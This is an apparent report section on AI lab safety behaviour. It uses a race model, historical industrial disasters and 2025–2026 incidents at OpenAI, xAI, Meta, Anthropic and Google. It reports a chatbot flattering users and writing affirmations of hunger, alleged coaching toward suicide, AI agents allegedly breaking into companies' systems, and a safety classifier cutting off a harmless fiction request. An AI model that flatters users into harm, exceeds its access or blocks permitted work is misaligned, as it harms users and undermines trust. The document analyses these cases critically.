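Shavell also considers safety regulation and criminal penalties. A regulator can require precautions before an accident, while the firm still has the money for them, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require. The threat of prison, a conscience or a fear of dying in the disaster could each influence an executive whose company has no more money to lose. The model leaves all of these out, so it describes what a firm would do for financial reasons alone.

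### What a race adds

Even a company that would lose everything in a disaster might cut corners if a rival were about to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and otherwise succeeds.

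A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit it gives up, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway in one race out of *n*, and in those races it has now added to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

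*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can choose more safety when it is further ahead. With a lead of Δ, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. If it chose any more, the second team would be tempted to take greater risks and overtake it.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, meaning that a team gains as much from abandoning all precautions as from having the largest possible advantage in capability.

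| Enmity (*e*) | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, capabilities known | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 22% |

A disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know everyone's capabilities. The last result surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team has a strong reason to take risks if it knows a rival is just behind it, but without any information about capabilities it has to plan for an average race.

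Higher stakes can make the race safer or more dangerous. A team's enmity is what it loses when a rival wins, divided by what it loses in a disaster, and teams take less care when enmity is higher. Enmity falls if the teams come to believe that a disaster would kill them, and rises if the prize for winning grows. It also stays high if a team expects other people to bear most of the harm from a disaster, so limited liability makes the race more dangerous.

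Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI labs, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also describes a single race with one prize, no regulator and no small accidents to learn from. Real labs release many AI models, and a lab that loses one race can still win the next.

### Two dangers at the Trinity test

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, handled two very different dangers from the same test. One, raised by the physicist Edward Teller, was that the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction spreading around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb's design, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior scientists. Compton later recalled thinking it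 "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Teller and two colleagues then concluded there was no danger, even if the bomb became much hotter than they expected. Hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. Their report still called for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The report dates from 1946, a year after the test, so it doesn't show how thorough the earlier calculations were.

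The other danger was fallout, the radioactive dust that the explosion would scatter over New Mexico. Weeks before the test, two of the project's scientists warned of a "definite danger" that dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation. Documents at the National Security Archive show that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave some attention to precautions because he wanted to avoid legal trouble, but was also determined to keep the test secret.

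The government put secrecy ahead of public safety. It warned none of the nearly half a million people who lived within 150 miles of the explosion on 16 July 1945, some of them only 12 miles away, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). The project had sent radiation badges to local post offices, but with so little explanation that people used them wrongly or not at all, according to Distillations. A report for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, quoted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, found that radiation in public areas reached about 10,000 times the level now allowed. The government did not evacuate people after the explosion.

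The project is the best historical example of an organisation that took a possible catastrophe seriously while neglecting a smaller harm. Its treatment of the people of New Mexico would have wrongly suggested that it would ignore the danger to the atmosphere. But the scientists would have died too if the atmosphere had caught fire, and checking the danger took only some physicists' time, whereas evacuating the towns would have revealed the test. The calculations were reassuring, so nobody learned whether the project would have given up the bomb if they had shown a serious danger.

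### After Three Mile Island and Bhopal

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation, but the companies that ran American reactors realised that another one could turn the public against all of them. That year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

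King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain why self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may have worked. Few companies were involved, and regulation limited competition between them. INPO also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox take the claim that INPO succeeded from Rees and do not test it. INPO did not prevent the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant.

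The chemical industry faced a similar problem after December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

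The programme set no pollution targets, and companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled any company for making too little progress.

King and Lenox measured toxic emissions at 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than average for their type of business, and then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. But few companies joined or left, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, but there is no sign that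 the programme helped its members cut theirs faster.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't.

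The results look better for accidents, the kind of harm that killed people in Bhopal, than for routine pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Its main estimate is that membership of the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave an estimate of only 0.66.

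The smaller figure is easier to believe. Slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that the main estimate was significant only at the 10% level. That estimate also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at plants outside it. The equivalent figure for accidents related to process safety or to the programme's codes is 6.7, which cannot be right because those accidents are a subset of the total.

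If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the precaution model can explain why: the companies took more care where they would have paid for the harm themselves. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and that companies can prevent some accidents just through senior managers' attention. Reducing pollution required expensive equipment, and the companies gained little by it because the law did not restrict several of the pollutants.

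From 2005 the association required members to get independent certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). A certifier may have much less influence than a regulator that can close a plant.

The programme may still have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after the industry's crisis, and less once the industry had begun to regulate itself. Investors may have seen real improvements in safety, or the programme may have reassured them without making the plants much safer.

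### Challenger and the comfort of near misses

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

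The stakes were clear when NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Senior people took part in the decision, and engineers objected. But every earlier shuttle had returned safely, even though hot gas had damaged the seals on several flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of Challenger, found that some engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

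The earlier flights gave the managers very little reason for such confidence. The programme had flown 24 successful flights before Challenger's last. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the risk of disaster on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. So the 24 successes were only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' estimate as on the engineers'.

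An error like the managers' can cancel the effect of high stakes. Suppose the firm with $100 billion to lose in the precaution model underestimates the chance of an accident by a factor of ten. It will spend $46 million on precaution instead of $69 million, and the expected harm to society will rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. If it underestimates the chance by a factor of 1,000, which was the gap between the NASA managers' estimate and the engineers', it will spend nothing.

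Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers often count near misses, events in which only chance prevents a disaster, as successes and so fail to learn from them. They distinguish the risk people feel from the risk people calculate. A manager may know that the odds of an accident have not changed and still feel safer after a near miss.

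Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not happen made riskier choices afterwards, such as taking no precautions against a hurricane, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The experiments tested individuals, and organisations may behave differently. Still, the finding fits the two American cases. The nuclear industry treated Three Mile Island as a disaster that had almost happened, while NASA's managers treated the damaged seals as evidence that the shuttle could fly with them.

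Organisations can also avoid learning about a danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Japanese nuclear industry's way of managing risk encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious problems persisted even though companies followed formal safety procedures.

### Where care rose and where it did not

Care depended more on who would bear the harm than on its size. It rose most clearly where the people in charge expected to suffer from the disaster themselves, as did the physicists who studied the atmosphere, the companies that set up INPO and, to a lesser extent, chemical companies that would have had to pay for accidents. Care did not rise in this way for the fallout or most toxic pollution, which harmed other people.

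Challenger is the exception. NASA had a great deal to lose, and after the accident it did not launch another shuttle for more than two and a half years. Its managers went ahead with the launch because they did not believe the risk was large. BP's executives made a similar mistake before the Texas City explosion, when they relied on a falling injury rate as a sign of safety. High stakes make an organisation careful only if the people who can stop a project believe the danger is real, and they may be the last to believe it if the warnings come from junior staff.

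Organisations were also more likely to take precautions that did not interfere with what they wanted most. The physicists could check Teller's idea without delaying the bomb, even though they believed they were racing Germany. By contrast, warning the towns would have ended the project's secrecy, and waiting for warmer weather would have meant another delay for NASA. Unlike frontier AI labs, which compete intensely, American nuclear companies hardly competed with one another, so they could spend money on safety without losing customers to a less careful rival.

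When precautions were burdensome, it helped to have an outsider who could enforce them. INPO could call on a regulator with the power to shut down a plant, whereas the chemical association could only persuade its members, and Thiokol's engineers could object to the launch but not prevent it. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project made its physicists study whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, so outside pressure is not always necessary, though that study placed little burden on the project.

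These are only a few cases, and people remember them because they were dramatic, so they can't show how often organisations become more careful. They do suggest what to look for in an AI lab. A lab that tests whether its model could help someone build a bioweapon has done something like the physicists' calculation, which is worthwhile but requires fairly little sacrifice. If the test finds a danger and the lab then holds the model back while a rival releases one, that is much stronger evidence that the stakes have changed the lab's behaviour.

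## How have AI labs handled everyday harms?

To compare AI labs fairly, an observer has to ask the same five questions about each case: what the lab knew beforehand, what it stood to gain, how fast it acted, what it disclosed, and whether the problem returned. The first two answers are evidence mainly about the lab's values, its speed is evidence about its ability, and its disclosures are evidence about its honesty. Checking whether the problem returned tests the labs' argument that they learn from small mistakes.

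### ChatGPT's flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

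OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the company released an update that made the model more flattering. OpenAI's own rules for its models also discouraged sycophancy. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it liked it. One likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement. OpenAI had therefore relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to launch it.

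OpenAI acted quickly once the problem was public. It finished the release on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore an earlier version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin" but praised the longer account that followed on 2 May (Willison, 2025). OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics looked good.

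OpenAI also said that it had reviewed general behaviour less rigorously than the severe risks it already tracked, such as help with bioweapons. If so, the missing test is only weak evidence about its bioweapons tests. The decision to launch is more worrying, because managers set aside experts' doubts when the measurements were favourable. BP's executives made a similar mistake when they trusted a falling injury rate, and a lab could make it with any kind of risk.

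### Suicides, delusions and the states' lawsuits

Complaints about GPT-4o continued after OpenAI restored the earlier version. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The company has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If the parents are right, the April update worsened an existing problem that restoring an earlier GPT-4o could not have solved.

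OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep GPT-4o. When it replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

By then OpenAI faced several more private lawsuits over suicides and delusions. Florida followed with its own suit in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to commit suicide or hurt others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states also say that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests ChatGPT. The cases may depend on whether judges and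 juries believe that OpenAI told the truth about its product (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. In August 2026 it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger limits on conversations about suicide and sex. It said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. Those figures may be accurate, but figures for teenagers overall are little evidence about the few users in most danger.

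Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that the incidents in the states' lawsuits may all predate ChatGPT's version for teenagers. The states doubt that the new version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product.

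The states also infer a risk of catastrophe from everyday harms. They accuse OpenAI of creating the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Idaho's lawyers list lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in a single sentence. The states want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI says it is reviewing its misaligned models and has found nothing close to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

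The states say OpenAI caused these harms by undermining safety in pursuit of profit. These are still allegations, but a trial could test whether the harms share that cause. Internal messages showing that the same executives cut both kinds of safety work to meet launch dates would be much better evidence of a common cause than a long list of unrelated harms.

### Grok's posts and pictures

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on Musk's social network X, so anyone can see its failures. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and, four days later, apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior". It explained that a faulty change to the software around the model, live for about 16 hours, had restored old instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and keep its replies engaging. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. Like OpenAI,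 xAI had made its chatbot worse by making it more agreeable.

xAI had received a clear warning two months earlier, when Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. It promised stricter reviews of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring, and it began to publish the instructions, which made it more open than most rivals. The July failure had a different technical cause, but a harmful change to the instructions had again reached the public. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day. In November, French prosecutors began to investigate posts in which Grok had repeated claims made by Holocaust deniers.

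The second episode did more direct harm. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI could have foreseen this, because The Verge had reported in August 2025 that the company's new video tool made a nude video of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

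Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, and said he knew of no naked images of minors. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. Critics said this turned abuse into a premium feature. About five days later xAI said it had stopped Grok on X from putting real people in revealing clothes. Reuters journalists then tested Grok again and found it still often produced sexualised pictures, even when they said the person had not consented.

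The delay is harder to excuse than the one in July. Finding a fault in a complicated system takes time, but a company can switch off an image tool in minutes. xAI kept the tool running while it looked for a narrower fix, and the delay harmed the victims.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Meta's written rules permitted harmful conduct by its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages on how the chatbots could behave. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* recounts that the rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, although they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

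Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were mistakes that contradicted company policy, and admitted that Meta had enforced that policy inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to release the updated document. In a letter, Senator Markey's office criticised Meta for acting only when the press exposed the rules.

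Court documents from New Mexico suggest that senior people at Meta had been warned long before. The state sued Meta in 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports the state's allegation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, let minors use AI companions after safety staff warned that these could engage in sexual interactions. A February 2024 summary said Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams proposed, in the name of "choice and non-censorship", while still blocking explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes one employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but the leaders of the AI group had resisted.

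Storyboard18 notes that Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages the state disclosed, so they show what colleagues believed he wanted. Stone denied the state's claims. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, shortly before the trial, and said it was building a new version with parental controls.

The courts have since ruled on Meta's treatment of children, though mostly in connection with social media. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it knew it was damaging young users' mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered changes that included restrictions on AI chatbots for minors. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that these changes apply only in New Mexico and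 have no deadline, and that Meta will appeal.

The two penalties come to $942 million. *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'* (Gil, 2026) reports that Meta took in $56 billion in the first three months of 2026, so it takes in the amount of the penalties in about a day and a half. Days later, four states took Meta to trial in California. Meta had said in a court filing that the states were seeking up to $1.4 trillion, almost as much as the company was worth.

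Less than ten days into that trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the cost at about $18 billion over ten years. About 30% of that is due only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms. Spread evenly, the full amount would be about 0.8% of Meta's revenue each year, at the early 2026 rate. Meta promised teenagers on Facebook and Instagram a default limit of two hours a day, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and stronger age checks. Its list of new protections does not mention AI chatbots.

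Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that an outside auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents, but that the public will probably not see the auditor's reports. The timing supports Steyer's view that Meta responds to large penalties, but it is less reassuring about risks for which no court has yet threatened one.

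### Private conversations

In the summer of 2025, two labs made the same privacy mistake within weeks of each other. One was OpenAI, which let ChatGPT users create a link to a conversation and tick a box to make it discoverable by search engines. Fast Company reported in late July that Google's results included thousands of these conversations, some with details of people's health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option within about a day and worked with search engines to remove the pages. Its head of security called the option a short-lived experiment that had made it too easy for people to share things by accident.

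xAI therefore had a public example of the danger. But in August Forbes found more than 370,000 Grok conversations in search results, because Grok's share button published them without warning users that search engines could find them. ChatGPT users had at least ticked a box. Something related happened to OpenAI in November 2025, when some users' ChatGPT prompts appeared in a Google tool that shows website owners how people find their pages. OpenAI said it had fixed a fault that affected a small number of searches. The causes were different, so this is only weak evidence that it had failed to learn.

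Anthropic's main privacy controversy was a policy choice. Until August 2025, the company generally did not train its models on consumers' conversations with its chatbot Claude, and it had used this as a selling point. It then announced that it would train on these conversations unless users opted out, and that it would keep participants' data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Business customers remained exempt. Anthropic said the data would help it improve Claude's abilities and detect misuse. It also had an obvious commercial interest in more training data.

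Anthropic told users about the change in advance, gave them several weeks to decide and let them change their minds later, though it could not withdraw their data from training already done. Critics objected to the design of the notice, which had a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch already set to allow training. Many people probably agreed without noticing. The change is weak evidence of dishonesty because Anthropic announced it. It is better evidence about values, since it shows that Anthropic would give up a distinctive protection for users when the protection became a disadvantage to the company.

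### Releases before the safety evidence

A rushed release shows how a lab weighs caution against time, even though it may harm nobody. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. Testers had had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023. One tester said that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. Several people told the newspaper that competition had prompted the change.

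OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and had balanced speed and thoroughness well. That is plausible, because an automated test can do in hours what once took people weeks, but it doesn't address the tester's point, because people need time to find dangers that nobody has yet written a test for. In July 2024 The Washington Post had already reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said then that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

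Google's lapse was to release Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. This is one of the apparently broken promises that Adler cited. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. It published a short card on 16 April, but outside experts complained that it contained too little about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking an international commitment. Google published a card for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on launch day in November.

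### Scores on the White House commitments

These cases are a selection of failures, so they cannot show how often labs keep their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their risks.

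The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. The highest scores were OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 80%, but they differ by a single indicator, which is too little to rank one company above the other. Google scored 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Meta and Amazon 67% each. Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. xAI had not signed and has no score.

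Companies did worst on the commitment most relevant to catastrophe, protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores fit the lower figure. A company with good security could still score low if it says little about its security to avoid helping thieves.

The scores measure what companies publish, which can differ greatly from what they do. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety organisations, but in the same year, 2024, its safety staff were allegedly losing the argument over romantic chatbots. OpenAI had the highest score but did not earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, which only Google and Inflection received. Four months after the period the study covers, OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite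 its testers' doubts. The missing point looks more informative than OpenAI's total score, although one case cannot establish that.

### Values, ability and honesty in the record

The table sets the main cases side by side. The entries on Meta's warnings and OpenAI's testing rest partly on allegations or unnamed sources.

| Case | Warning beforehand | Possible gain | Time to act | Disclosure | Did it return? |
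|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: flattering update | Some testers' doubts | Happier users | Four days from first release | Detailed, within days of the rollback | Lawsuits also concern other versions of GPT-4o |
| xAI: antisemitic posts | Similar failure in May | More engaging replies | About 16 hours | Cause and apology after four days | Yes, in November |
| xAI: sexualised images | Press report in August | Use of a new feature | More than two weeks | Little | Yes, after the fix |
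| Meta: chatbot rules | Safety staff's objections | Growth of AI companions | After Reuters asked | Withheld the new rules | Unclear |
| OpenAI: chats in search results | Obvious risk of accidental sharing | Wider use of shared chats | About a day after press reports | Short statement | A different leak in November |
| Anthropic: training on chats | Deliberate choice | More training data | Not applicable | Announced in advance | Not applicable |
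| OpenAI: shorter testing | Similar complaints in 2024 | Earlier launches | No known reversal | Disputes the criticism | Yes, from 2024 to 2025 |
| Google: late model card | Its own earlier promise | Earlier launch | 22 days | Short report | Not with Gemini 3 Pro |

The cases that tell us most about a lab's values are those in which it had a warning and went ahead. Meta's is the most serious, because approving a written rule takes deliberation and several departments signed off on this one. OpenAI's testers were only vaguely uneasy about the flattering update, and a careful lab might have overruled them too. In nearly every case, the lab stood to gain users, data or time, and much of the harm fell on other people. Labs could face the same temptation with a dangerous model, although their leaders would have more to fear from a pandemic than from a lawsuit.

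The labs were much better at repairing harm than at preventing it. OpenAI withdrew a faulty model in days and a faulty privacy setting in about one day, which supports its claim that it can learn from releases. But the repair usually began after users or journalists had noticed the problem, which would be too late for a stolen model or an engineered virus. Everyday harms mostly show how well a lab responds to harm, but its ability to prevent harm matters most in a catastrophe.

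The evidence on honesty varies most between labs. OpenAI published an account of its sycophancy failure that gave its critics much of their evidence, which a company trying to hide the failure would not have done. But the states accuse it of misleading the public about its testing, and if they prove this, it should count for more than the sycophancy itself. A jury has already found that Meta concealed what it knew about dangers to children on its social networks. A careful company would rarely do that, so the verdict is stronger evidence than most of the lapses in the table, even though it does not concern AI models.

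### Whose failures become public

One lab can have far more scandals than another simply because it has more users. Suppose two labs take equal care, and one user in ten million suffers a harm serious enough to reach court. A chatbot with 800 million users would produce 80 cases, and one with 20 million would produce two. The states say that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, so it has fewer lonely teenagers among its users. Its shorter list of such cases is therefore only weak evidence that it takes more care.

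Some labs are also easier to observe. Grok's worst replies appeared on a public network, whereas outsiders may never see a similar reply in a private chat. Zuckerberg's alleged views on chatbots became public because New Mexico sued and obtained Meta's internal messages. Nobody has published a comparable set of messages from Google or Anthropic about their chatbots. The people who bring cases also have their own interests. Private lawyers look for defendants who can pay, and seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans.

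Scores based on published documents have the opposite bias, because labs that publish the most about themselves score higher. OpenAI therefore leads both the White House scores and the list of lawsuits, and neither position shows how careful it is compared with its rivals. Rates of harm would be more useful. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million of 800 million users. To compare labs, outsiders would need the same figure from each, measured the same way, and a record of how often each chatbot responded safely.

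## What did AI labs do once their models became dangerous?

Since the spring of 2025, AI labs have had to decide what to do with models they considered dangerous. These decisions are the closest thing to a direct test of how a lab behaves when catastrophe is possible. None of the episodes was a catastrophe, so they show how labs respond to a warning, and labs may respond differently to a disaster.

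A lab's restraint is good evidence of care only when the lab acted voluntarily and gave something up, because a careless lab will also obey a government order or hold back a product that would hurt its business.

### The first dangerous models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of protection in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. All its earlier models had been at level two. The new level was meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing its weights. Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also had more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave its systems, so that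 a thief would need longer to copy something as large as a model.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections and described them as a precaution. But its policy required them unless the company had determined that the model was well below the danger threshold, so doubt alone triggered the rule. Anthropic still deserves some credit for admitting the doubt, because it could have claimed that Opus 4 lacked dangerous biological abilities. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all made that claim about their slightly weaker models without showing that it was true. But Stein-Perlman also presumes that Anthropic exempted insiders from its security standard because it could not have met the old standard.

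OpenAI described its preparations for dangerous biological abilities in June 2025, before any of its models had reached the "High" threshold. It first applied that rating in July, to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online. Google DeepMind followed in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and users had it for weeks before the company announced in August that the model might be dangerous and needed safeguards.

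All four companies released their models. The safeguards used some computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Kaj Sotala, a reader of Stein-Perlman's post, had asked Claude how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, and Claude stopped in the middle of a sentence about "biological monitoring". These drawbacks are real, but a company would lose much more by not selling the model. The episodes of 2025 show that labs will accept such drawbacks when the safeguards allow a launch to go ahead, but not what a lab would do if it had no adequate safeguards.

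### Promises that gave way

Twenty companies had already agreed, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 20 never published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also lists the French company Mistral as a signatory without one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published theirs. Writing a framework costs little compared with training a model, so expense is a poor excuse for not publishing one.

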